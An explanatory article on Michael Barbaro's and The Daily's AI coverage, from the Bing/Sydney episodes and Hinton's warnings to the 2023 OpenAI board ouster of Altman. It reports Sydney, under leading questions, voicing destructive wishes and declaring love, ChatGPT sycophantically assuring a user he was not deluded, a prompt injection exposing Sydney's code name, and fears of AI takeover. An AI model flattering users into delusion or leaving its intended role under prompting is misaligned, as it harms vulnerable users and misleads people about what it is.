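# Michael Barbaro's coverage of OpenAI, Altman's ouster and AI fears on The Daily

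## Who is Michael Barbaro, and when does The Daily speak for him?

Michael Barbaro is an American journalist and the founding host of The Daily, the weekday news podcast of The New York Times. He has presented it since its first episode on February 1, 2017, and has shared the role with colleagues since 2022. From early 2023, the podcast repeatedly covered artificial intelligence, including chatbots, the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and AI companies' use of copyrighted work. In these episodes the host mostly interviews a guest, so identifying Barbaro's own views takes some care.

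OpenAI is the San Francisco company that released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary sentences. It runs on a language model, which engineers train to produce text, chiefly by having it predict the next word in large amounts of existing text.

After Yale, where he edited the student newspaper, Barbaro joined The Washington Post in 2002 and covered the biotechnology industry. He moved to the Times in 2005 and covered Walmart and the retail trade, then New York's City Hall, then national politics. In August 2016 he began hosting The Run-Up, a twice-weekly podcast about the presidential election that ended with the vote in November. He never had the technology companies as a beat, and on AI he depends on colleagues who did. In a 2017 interview for Nieman Lab's *Newsonomics*, he said that nobody can study all of The Daily's subjects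 and that he does not have to, since "the reporters are the authorities on it".

The Daily grew out of The Run-Up, particularly election night in 2016, when three Times political journalists reacted in the studio to the result as it came in. Barbaro thought the way they openly grappled with what the paper had got right and wrong was unlike anything in the next morning's print edition. On launch day, Owen (2017) asked him in *With its new daily podcast, The New York Times attempts to break* how the podcast would differ from existing news programmes. He described those programmes as formal, sometimes stale and "voice-of-God", and said his own would be conversational, probing and "really transparent".

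The Daily gained listeners quickly. The Times counted 3.8 million in August 2017, and in August 2020 its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, put the daily audience at more than 3.5 million. The figures for 2026 are rankings, which place the show among the two or three most widely heard podcasts in the country but don't show whether its audience has grown or shrunk since 2020. Edison Research, which surveys weekly podcast listeners in the United States aged 13 and over, ranked The Daily third by reach in the third quarter of 2026, behind The Joe Rogan Experience and Crime Junkie. The list appears in Podnews' *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026), whose title gives the wrong quarter. Podtrac, which measures only participating networks, ranked The Daily second by monthly US audience in September 2026, according to Talkers' *Crime Junkie Stays Atop Podtrac’s September 2026 Top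 Podcasts Chart* (2026).

### How an episode comes together

Most episodes last 20 to 30 minutes. The host reads a scripted introduction that names the story and usually the question the episode will address. Most of the rest is an interview with a Times journalist. Producers cut archive clips into the interview, such as a politician's speech or an old news broadcast. The host ends with a few other headlines of the day.

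Barbaro described the show's working day to Nieman Lab in October 2017. Someone from the team went to the newsroom's 9:30 news meeting, and at 10:15 the whole team met to choose a story. They then spent between half an hour and two hours discussing where to start the story, where to take it and where it might end. Next, Barbaro and a couple of producers telephoned the reporter. "We would never draft questions without first talking to the reporter," he said, because the reporter knows far too much that the team does not. He called the conversation a brainstorm and wanted to hear, among other things, what the reporter thought was the big idea in the story. The team drafted questions after the call, tried to record between one and four in the afternoon, and usually finished the episode between seven and nine in the evening.

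By the time Barbaro asks a guest a question on the air, he has generally heard a version of the answer, and the question may come from what the guest told him that morning. The guest has therefore partly shaped the conversation before the recording starts. Barbaro did insist that the team stays open to an interview going in another direction, and some of the surprise listeners hear must be real.

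Barbaro's words on air are also edited, and the team chooses which take to use. For *The Voice of a Generation*, a profile in New York magazine, Schneier (2020) watched Barbaro begin a question to the reporter Dana Goldstein about when the United States had started to feel anxious, break off, say "Too much", take a breath and start again. Barbaro has told Nieman Lab that audio has no single author, whereas a print article can have one.

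Barbaro's most recognisable habit is to restate a guest's point as a question. After the guest explains something at length, he compresses it into a sentence with a questioning lift at the end, and the guest confirms or corrects it. This gives listeners who lost the thread a second chance and lets him move on to the next part of the story. But his summary can drop qualifications such as "maybe" and "some people think", and if the guest then says "exactly", listeners are likely to remember the unqualified version. It is therefore worth checking in every case whether the guest accepts the summary or puts the qualifications back.

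Barbaro explains his interventions as a service to the audience. In 2017, an interviewer reminded him that when a white nationalist used the phrase "cosmopolitan white nationalists" on the podcast, he had paused and repeated it as a question. Barbaro replied that this was his job, and he credited the principle to Carolyn Ryan, his editor during the 2016 campaign: "You exist as an advocate for the listener." Such an advocate asks what he thinks the listener wants to know, even when he already knows the answer. Rachel Quester, the podcast's supervising producer, gave radio professionals much the same advice in 2026. Podnews' *'The Daily' offers five things to know about podcasting* (2026) reports that her lessons included meeting listeners where they are and not trying to be the smartest person in the room. A host of The Daily who sounds baffled by a technology may therefore be genuinely confused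 or may be asking on the listener's behalf.

Barbaro's well-known habit of saying "hmm" while a guest talks is also poor evidence that he agrees, since the sound encourages the guest to continue. He told Nieman Lab that he has an instinctive way of "affirming people with my sounds", which the executive producer, Lisa Tobin, taught him to embrace without becoming too conscious of it.

Two of Barbaro's stated preferences give a fair standard for judging the AI episodes. In *Michael Barbaro*, a short monologue for PBS, he complained that most news stories begin in the middle, and said that The Daily starts much earlier, at the point a listener needs in order to understand. He also described the night in 2017 when American missiles struck Syria. He asked Helene Cooper, who covered the Pentagon, whether the United States was now at war with Syria, and she said she did not know. Her answer delighted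 him, and he told the story in more than one interview. He ought to welcome the same answer from guests on AI, since many questions about it had no settled answer in 2023.

### The other hosts and the guests on AI

Barbaro was The Daily's only regular host for its first five years. In March 2022, the Times made Sabrina Tavernise, a national correspondent who had just been reporting from Ukraine, its second host. The two hosted different episodes each week, according to Press Gazette's *New co-host at flagship New York Times podcast* (2022). In a note to staff, the editors said that Barbaro himself thought the podcast had "grown too big for one person". Every AI episode from 2023 came after this change, so the date alone does not show who hosted it.

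Tavernise announced in December 2024 that she would go back to reporting. In April 2025 the Times named two successors, Rachel Abrams and Natalie Kitroeff, who had both filled in as guest hosts. Abrams had been on the team that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2018 for exposing sexual harassment, and Kitroeff was the paper's bureau chief in Mexico City. Dolnick, Szuchman and other editors told staff in a memo, *Natalie Kitroeff and Rachel Abrams Join the 'The Daily' as Co-Hosts*, that Abrams would start immediately and Kitroeff in June. Barbaro welcomed them in the same memo, saying that the podcast had become better and more creative each time it added hosts.

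The Daily's regular guests on AI were Kevin Roose and Cade Metz. Metz is a technology reporter who covers AI for the Times, and he wrote *Genius Makers*, a 2021 history of the researchers and companies behind modern AI. Roose was a technology columnist who also hosted the Times's technology podcast, Hard Fork, with Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer. One of the stories Roose discussed on The Daily was his own long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. He told Longform, a podcast about writers, that print feels permanent, and that he liked being able to say on a podcast that he did not know what to make of something and "ask me again in a month".

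The difference between the two jobs matters because the Times restricts what its journalists may say in public. Its October 2017 social media guidelines bar newsroom staff from expressing partisan opinions, promoting political views or endorsing candidates. Under its ethics handbook, *Ethical Journalism*, staff should generally say nothing on air that could not appear under their byline in the paper. Opinion columnists and editorial writers have more leeway because the paper employs them to give opinions. Roose was somewhere in between. His column ran in the business pages, under the newsroom's editors, but a column there may use the first person and argue for a conclusion that a reporter like Metz would normally attribute to someone else. So when Roose called a chatbot frightening or thrilling on The Daily, he was doing his ordinary work. Barbaro, as a host from the newsroom, is under much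 the same restrictions as Metz.

It is harder to say how tightly the rules bind Barbaro. They mainly cover party politics, and the danger of chatbots was not a partisan issue in 2023, so a host had some room to sound alarmed or impressed. Barbaro's own account of the limit is looser than the handbook's. "I don't think The Daily should ever be my therapy session," he told Longform in October 2017, before adding that he was a human being and that one interview had hit him "right in the stomach".

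Roose no longer works for the Times. Podnews' *A new home for Kevin Roose and Casey Newton* (2026) reported that he and Newton had moved to NPR, the American public radio network, for a new show called Machine Gods, which was due to start in October 2026. Korach's *The Times' Talent Trap* (2026) counts them among several video and podcast stars who left the paper within a few months. Roose spoke as a Times columnist when he appeared on The Daily in 2023, but he now speaks for himself and his new employer.

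### Whose view is it?

A web search found no interview, essay or talk outside The Daily in which Barbaro discusses AI, which would have been the easiest way to learn what he thinks about it. The search was not exhaustive, and he may well have made a passing remark on a stage or in a newsletter. He does appear in public as himself, as when he moderated a panel of podcast hosts at the DealBook Summit, a Times conference, in December 2025. Subscribers could hear the panel as The Daily's *Journalism, Interrupted* (2025), but it was about the state of the media, and his role as moderator was again to ask questions.

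In January 2021 Barbaro apologised for privately pressing several journalists to pull back their criticism of Caliphate, another Times podcast. The incident had nothing to do with AI, but it is a reason to listen closely when The Daily covers a dispute in which the Times has a stake.

The episodes are nearly the only source for Barbaro's view of AI, and they contain four kinds of evidence that should be kept separate. The best is Barbaro saying plainly during an interview that something worries or puzzles him. The scripted introductions also belong in this category, but they are weaker evidence because he reads them on behalf of a team.

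A single question that implies a view is weak evidence that Barbaro holds it. If he asked a guest, "So they built something they can't control?", he might believe it, but he might equally be summarizing what the guest had just said or asking on behalf of a listener who is thinking it. A pattern of such questions across several episodes would be stronger evidence if they all leaned the same way and went beyond what the guests had said.

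A guest's claim, such as a prediction by Roose, is the guest's own, even if Barbaro only murmurs in response and doesn't challenge it. But Barbaro and his producers together decide how to frame the story, including whether to interview Roose and whether to end the episode on his prediction.

An episode that Tavernise, Abrams or Kitroeff hosted can show how The Daily covered a subject and is sometimes useful for comparison, but it is not evidence of what Barbaro thinks.

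## How did The Daily explain the dangers of chatbots?

The danger The Daily described kept changing. In December 2022 it was a program that might be too clever. Two months later it was a search engine that had told a reporter to leave his wife, and in May 2023 it was that machines might escape human control. By 2025 the podcast was telling stories of people who had fallen in love with a chatbot or lost touch with reality while talking to one. The Times's notes for the 2022 and 2023 episodes name the guest but not the host, so they show only how the podcast framed the danger, not how Barbaro himself did.

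### ChatGPT, December 2022

Roose came on The Daily sixteen days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The episode, The New York Times' *Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?* (2022), introduced the chatbot as a breakthrough that put "extraordinary powers" in the hands of anyone with internet access. Its summary says ChatGPT could write essays, television scripts and code, and answer maths questions. The summary mentions no risks, and only the title expresses any worry.

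"Too smart" was an odd worry to choose, because ChatGPT's most common fault at the time was making things up. It was trained to predict likely words, so it could produce a plausible title for a book that didn't exist. Thompson (2023), introducing an interview with Roose two months after the December episode, said that these programs could pass medical licensing exams but also recommended nonexistent books. A listener who remembered only the December episode's title would have been badly prepared for made-up answers, the problem most users were going to encounter.

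The 33-minute episode had room for caveats that a short summary does not, and Roose had thought about the risks. The same day, he appeared on another podcast, which Beutler, in *Reading the GPT Leaves*, advertised as covering the amazing upheavals, the scary ones and "the robot apocalypse ones". Beutler began by asking listeners to imagine the days just before Friendster, MySpace and Facebook. He also asked whether early AI tools could do more harm than good in the near term, well before any machine was clever enough to be a threat in itself. The comparison with social media suggests the danger that a product will spread to hundreds of millions of people before anyone knows what it does to them, which is less dramatic than excessive intelligence and easier to check.

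### Two Bing episodes in three days

In early February 2023, Microsoft relaunched its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology inside it. The Daily's February 15 episode, "The Online Search Wars", covered the commercial question of whether Microsoft's product could change how people search the web, a business that Google dominated. Roose liked the new Bing and had announced that he was making it the default search engine on his desktop computer, according to Next Big Idea Club's introduction to a later conversation with him. On February 17, he returned for "The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast."

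Roose had his long conversation with the chatbot late on February 14, and the first episode came out the next morning. Since the team normally records in the afternoon, he had almost certainly taped the interview for that episode before the conversation. The show's shift in focus from competition to menace therefore came from new evidence, and neither Roose nor the host had to reconsider what he already knew. This also suggests that early product reviews can miss problems, since Roose was impressed after a week of testing and it took two hours of deliberate pushing to bring out the behaviour that alarmed him.

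Roose told Thompson how he had pushed the Bing chatbot. He had seen screenshots from other users testing its limits, and he began by asking which abilities it wished it had. Then he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked Bing about its own. The chatbot described at length the destructive things its shadow self would do if it had the chance. Later replies mentioned stealing nuclear secrets and releasing a deadly virus. For roughly the last third of the conversation, it repeatedly declared its love for Roose, until he gave up and closed the chat. The transcript is about 10,000 words long.

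The summary of The New York Times' *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast* includes the results of this conversation but omits the questions that led to them. It says the chatbot "revealed that it identified as Sydney", wanted to be human, loved Roose and thought he should leave his wife. Roose concludes, "Something is not right." Fortune (2023) reported the same day that Sydney was the code name developers had used while building the product.

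Roose also says in the summary that Microsoft had not intended to build this into a search engine, and he was right. He took the conversation to Microsoft before he published, and he told Thompson that the company was clearly surprised. In the following days Microsoft capped the length of conversations, first at eleven replies by his count and then at five, before loosening the limit. The chatbot also began declining to answer most questions about itself, apparently because Microsoft had changed it.

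But "something is not right" is a vague description of a danger. Nobody had come to harm, and Bing had no means of stealing nuclear secrets. Roose was more precise in print. The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) compares the chatbot to a moody teenager trapped inside a second-rate search engine. The column also names a specific fear that held up better than anything in the episode's title, which is that such programs would learn to influence their users and talk some of them into harmful acts.

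The Daily returned to the subject for a third time that week on Sunday, when it ran a full episode of Roose's Hard Fork. The New York Times' *Sunday Special* (2023) was billed as a discussion of why Microsoft's tool seemed more powerful, and more unsettling, than Roose and his co-host had first thought. All three episodes relied on the same journalist, who by then was also the main subject of the story. A computer scientist who builds language models could have given an outside explanation of the conversation.

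### Why a program can declare its love

A language model writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. It takes all the text so far, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies, and calculates how probable each possible next word is. The software picks one of the probable words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities reflect the model's training text, which includes many love letters, confessions and novels in which a machine wants to be free.

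Roose's questions did much to shape the chatbot's replies. A model asked to describe a hidden self with forbidden desires is likely to produce a confession, because people tend to write one after a question like that. The confession then becomes part of the text from which the model calculates its next reply, so a strange tone can reinforce itself over two hours. Capping the number of replies was therefore a sensible fix. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar point to Roose for his column, saying that the further a user leads the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. Scott could not say why this particular conversation had turned to love.

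None of these steps requires the program to feel anything, and different questions could have led the same calculation to produce hate mail. The declaration of love is therefore no evidence that the program loved anyone, though a transcript can't prove that it felt nothing either. In a podcast interview, the journalist Basu said that emotional attachment to computers shows something about the human capacity for love and nothing about a machine's.

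Roose wrote in his column that Sydney was not sentient and that the model was guessing at suitable answers, perhaps drawing on science fiction about machines that seduce people. The episode's summary doesn't say this, and its verbs "revealed" and "identified as" suggest a person with a secret, though it does direct listeners to the full transcript. Next Big Idea Club, which also said Sydney was not sentient, reported that the published conversation left many readers wondering whether it was.

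Pirate Wires (2023), a newsletter about technology and politics, published the sharpest criticism within days. It called the Times's presentation of the conversation "dishonest in its framing and execution" and the most notable piece of "AI hysteria" to date. It complained that newcomers to the subject, presumably including most Times readers, would want to know what artificial intelligence is and what the models can do, but could not learn this from Roose. It also objected to the widespread belief that the chatbot had named itself. The code name had come out earlier through a prompt injection, in which a user types text designed to make a program reveal hidden instructions from its developers.

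The complaint about framing is largely fair to the episode's summary, which quotes the creepiest lines without explaining how a model comes to write them. The charge of dishonesty is much weaker. Roose published the whole transcript, including his own leading questions, and Pirate Wires conceded that it looked authentic and complete, unlike most of the screenshots then circulating. Bing also malfunctioned without leading questions. When another user asked where the new Avatar film was showing, it wrongly gave the year as 2022, and when he corrected it, it told him that he had "not been a good user" and should apologise.

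### Geoffrey Hinton's warning

The next big episode on the dangers of AI, on May 30, 2023, relied on the authority of Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist who had spent half a century on neural networks. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of millions or billions of numerical connections, and every modern chatbot runs on one. Hinton had left Google at the beginning of that month so he could speak freely about the risks. The New York Times' *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* called his warning one of the sharpest and most urgent, from "a man who helped invent the technology". Metz, who had broken the news of Hinton's departure, interviewed him and is the episode's only listed guest.

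Hinton warned of several different harms. In Metz's May 1 article, Hinton said he expected false pictures, videos and text to flood the internet until ordinary people could no longer tell what was true. He thought AI might take away more than drudge work, and he saw no good way to stop bad actors from misusing it. His largest fear was about control. Two days before the episode, *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI* (Allyn, 2023) reported his worry that systems more intelligent than people might acquire bad motives and take over.

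Hinton was surer of some of these predictions than of others. Convincing fakes already existed in May 2023, so the forecast about disinformation only required more of them, while the takeover depended on machines that nobody had built. Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he told Metz that he no longer believed it. This was a large change of mind, and a lifetime of building neural networks made him well placed to judge how fast the technology was moving. It gave him less authority on whether such a machine would want anything. On the regrets in the episode's title, Hinton told Metz that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it.

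Experts who disagreed with Hinton were easy to find. In early May, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the scientists who had laid the foundations of modern AI disagreed about what the dangers were and how to prevent them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, publicly dismissed the fear of a takeover. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Daily listed no guest from that side of the debate. If listeners heard the opposing case, it came from Metz, whose article had noted that many of Hinton's own students and colleagues considered the threat hypothetical.

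On the day the episode came out, several hundred researchers and executives, including Hinton and Altman, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Attachment and delusion

In 2025 The Daily shifted its focus from what AI might someday do to what chatbots were already doing to some users. The guest was Kashmir Hill, who covers technology and privacy for the Times. "She Fell in Love With ChatGPT", in February, drew on her reporting about a married woman who had set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and named it Leo. Each conversation could hold only a limited amount of text. When the woman reached the limit, she had to start again with a version of Leo that had forgotten the details of their relationship, and she grieved each time. Unlike Roose, who had wanted Sydney to stop declaring its love, the woman had become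 attached to the chatbot herself, though she knew it was software.

Hill returned in September for "Trapped in a ChatGPT Spiral". She had spent the summer reporting on people whose conversations with chatbots had badly distorted their sense of reality. One of them, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a simple question about pi. He spent some 300 hours over the next three weeks talking with it and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether he was deluded, and it assured him he was not. Hill also reported on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

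By 2025 the behaviour people feared from chatbots had almost reversed. Sydney had contradicted and insulted its users and had told Roose that his marriage was unhappy, while ChatGPT was more likely to agree with people too readily. Companies train their chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate answers highly when they are flattering. OpenAI withdrew one update that April because it had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

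The length of the conversation mattered in both years. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Microsoft had learned much the same from Roose's chat in February 2023. Roose was a reporter deliberately provoking the chatbot, and he stopped when he had had enough, whereas Brooks and Raine were ordinary users who talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months. The Daily's earlier episode included evidence of the problem with long conversations but focused on how eerie the chatbot was, when a warning about the danger to lonely or excitable users would have been more useful.

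Roose was again the guest in 2026 for "A.I. Is Outsmarting Its Creators". The Daily had asked in a December 2022 title whether AI had become too smart, but now it stated outright that AI was outsmarting the people who build it.

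## How did Barbaro explain Altman's ouster, and was the explanation right?

Barbaro hosted "Inside the Coup at OpenAI", The Daily's 28-minute episode of November 22, 2023, with Metz as his guest. Five days earlier, OpenAI's board had fired Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The episode placed the firing in the context of a division in Silicon Valley between optimists and pessimists about AI. Later evidence suggests that the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them. Fear of AI probably made their distrust more serious, but there is little sign that it caused the firing by itself.

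### A coup within the rules

The episode starts with the idea of a boardroom coup, a familiar business story in which directors turn on the chief executive. The comparison helped newcomers follow the story and captured the speed and secrecy of the ouster. But a coup normally means an illegal seizure of power, and OpenAI's directors were entitled to dismiss Altman.

The word "coup" also suited Altman's side. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to remove Altman, testified in 2026 that the board had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But she knew of the calls only second-hand, and many journalists with no stake in the outcome also called the ouster a coup.

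Metz then described Altman, who had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and had become the best-known person in the AI business after ChatGPT's release. Newton, Roose's co-host on Hard Fork, called him "a kind of roving AI diplomat" that week in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Newton also thought the directors' silence had made Altman the hero of the story. The Daily could hardly avoid this problem, since Altman had a public career to describe and few listeners would have heard of the people who fired him.

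### Six directors and $13 billion

Listeners needed to know how a nonprofit came to control one of the world's most valuable start-ups. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit because they didn't want a single profit-seeking company to own a machine more intelligent than people. They set out to raise $1 billion, but about four years later they concluded that even this would not pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could sell stakes to investors. Microsoft had pledged $13 billion by November 2023 (Fortune, 2023), but the money gave it no control over the nonprofit's board and no vote on who ran OpenAI.

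Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can replace them, but OpenAI's directors answered to no shareholders. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits humanity. (AGI is a loosely defined term for a system that can reason at least as well as a person.) The board could therefore make a decision that cost Microsoft billions without asking Microsoft.

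After several departures, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, who directed strategy at a Georgetown University research centre; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever joined the three outsiders, giving them four votes against Altman.

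According to the episode, Sutskever "broke the tie". That is a loose but defensible description of the numbers. The three outsiders were half of the board, so they could not have outvoted Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together. But the board never held a tied vote that Sutskever then settled.

The phrase is more misleading about Sutskever's role, because it suggests he was undecided and caught in the middle. He testified under oath in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo, and he thought the appropriate response to it was "Termination." Metz could not have known the memo's contents in 2023, though Newton had already noted that, by some accounts,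 Sutskever had led the effort.

The board fired Altman on Friday, November 17. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and Sutskever apologised for his part in the firing.

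The two sides agreed late on Tuesday that Altman would return, presumably after Barbaro and Metz had recorded their interview. For most of the episode, the two therefore discussed the outcome as undecided, and listeners learned of his return only in an addition at the end.

### Optimists and pessimists

The optimists in the episode expected AI to bring great benefits and wanted companies to build it quickly. The pessimists feared that it might escape human control, as Hinton had warned that spring, and wanted more caution. Barbaro himself called the technology "a little bit scary" during the interview.

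Barbaro rightly asked Metz whether the firing fitted the split between the camps, and Metz said that the reason for the firing was unknown. Barbaro then suggested that the board had defeated its own aim, overlooking Metz's uncertainty and assuming that he knew what the aim was. If the directors wanted to slow AI down, they failed badly, because they nearly drove Altman and his staff to Microsoft, where no nonprofit would have restrained them. If they wanted a chief executive whose word they could rely on, they still lost, but the outcome was much less ironic.

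About a week after Barbaro, Columbia Journalism Review also explained the affair through two schools of thought about AI, with Hinton in one and LeCun in the other. It quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it".

On the day of the episode, the public evidence was mixed. Sutskever had told employees that Altman's removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that would benefit everyone. Some of them took this as a reference to the speed of development. Over the weekend, The Atlantic had published a long report by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel about rifts inside the company. The programmer Simon Willison linked to it in a note with the same title, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, and thought it strongly supported the theory that OpenAI's people had split over commercial speed and safety.

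Two people with inside knowledge had denied this. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees on Saturday that the decision had nothing to do with safety and blamed a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Shear wrote on Sunday that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Shear's denial was more persuasive because the directors who fired Altman had just hired Shear, whereas Lightcap had been working for Altman. But Shear did not rule out a general unease about safety.

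The Times had also reported on November 21 that Altman and Toner had fallen out over an academic paper she had co-written. Altman reportedly thought the paper was too critical of OpenAI and too favorable to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, and he allegedly tried to remove her from the board. A journalist could read that quarrel as a dispute about safety or as a struggle for control of the board.

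Metz reasonably offered the two camps as background, and he was right not to name a cause. But the board had said its reason was Altman's lack of candour, and Lightcap and Shear both denied a dispute over safety. The board's distrust of Altman therefore deserved at least as much attention that day as the two camps did.

### What came out later

In December 2023 OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from worries about safety, security, the company's finances or how fast it was developing AI. If they were right, the two-camp account does not explain the firing, because the camps disagreed about the pace of development.

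There are reasons to treat the summary carefully. OpenAI did not publish the review itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. According to OpenAI (2023), directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers oversaw the review and chose the law firm. Both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and Altman later testified that he had insisted on a new board that "would work with me". Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent.

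The finding is credible because Altman's opponents on the board, who had no motive to protect him, have given nearly the same reason. Much of their evidence emerged in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley told the court, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

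Sutskever opened his memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots he included as evidence came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with the other people involved. Asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also claimed that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. The memo and Murati's own testimony are therefore not two independent sources.

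Murati did repeat the central complaint under oath, saying that Altman would tell one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). Her most specific example concerned OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), she testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. She asked Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's, so she made sure the model went through the review anyway. Musk's lawyer alleged in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, the model named in Sutskever's memo, without any safety review, but Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether it had gone through one.

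Altman denies lying. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that under cross-examination in May 2026, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He has a good case against the way the board treated him. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal", although they had the authority to fire him. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati had complained about Altman but wanted him to stay.

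The trial did not decide whether Altman had deceived anyone. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that it did not rule on the merits. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026).

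### Distrust or fear?

Distrust is the much better-supported cause of the ouster. The board gave it as the reason on the day it fired Altman, WilmerHale confirmed that it was the board's real reason, and both Toner and McCauley repeated it under oath. The evidence that Altman deserved the distrust is weaker, because so much of it traces back to Murati.

The best evidence for the two-camp account is what the directors did over the following weekend. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner replied, in effect, that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also recalled a brief discussion of a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. People who thought of OpenAI mainly as a business would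 not have behaved like this. But both discussions took place after the firing, so they are better evidence of how far the directors were willing to go for the mission than of why they fired Altman on Friday.

A director who fears that AI could be catastrophic, and who relies on the chief executive to learn how the company is testing it, also has more reason than most to act on a false statement about a safety review. McCauley said that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". She and Toner had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with limited resources and was an early funder of research into AI's long-term dangers. Directors without those worries might have put up with Altman for longer. Even so, Murati described her own criticism as "completely management related",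 and D'Angelo, who had probably asked Sutskever for the memo, kept his seat on the board when Altman returned.

Dividing people into two camps made it easy for newcomers to understand why sensible directors might put caution ahead of a $13 billion partner. The division was much less useful for understanding people who belonged in both camps or neither. Altman had signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and was also pushing OpenAI to release products quickly. Some critics thought talk of doom mainly served Microsoft and Google, because it implied that only large companies could be trusted with AI.

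The camps also don't explain the staff revolt well, because at least two of the roughly 700 people who signed the letter calling for Altman's return had reasons other than optimism about AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared that its employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. Sutskever signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

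### Had the safeguards lost?

Barbaro also asked Metz whether the safeguards had lost. "Not necessarily," Metz replied. The terms of Altman's return gave this answer some support. The nonprofit still controlled the company, neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and the new board agreed to investigate the affair. Columbia Journalism Review considered the same terms but judged that supporters of accelerating AI research appeared to have won.

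Later events mostly favour Barbaro's more pessimistic reading, though Metz's answer was fair on November 22. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. That same year, OpenAI broke up two teams that worked on the long-term dangers of AI, and Campbell left because she saw no other role there in which she could do the work she wanted. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* quotes Altman conceding on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. By the time of the trial he was running both the nonprofit and the company it oversees. Musk's lawyer asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, and Altman eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

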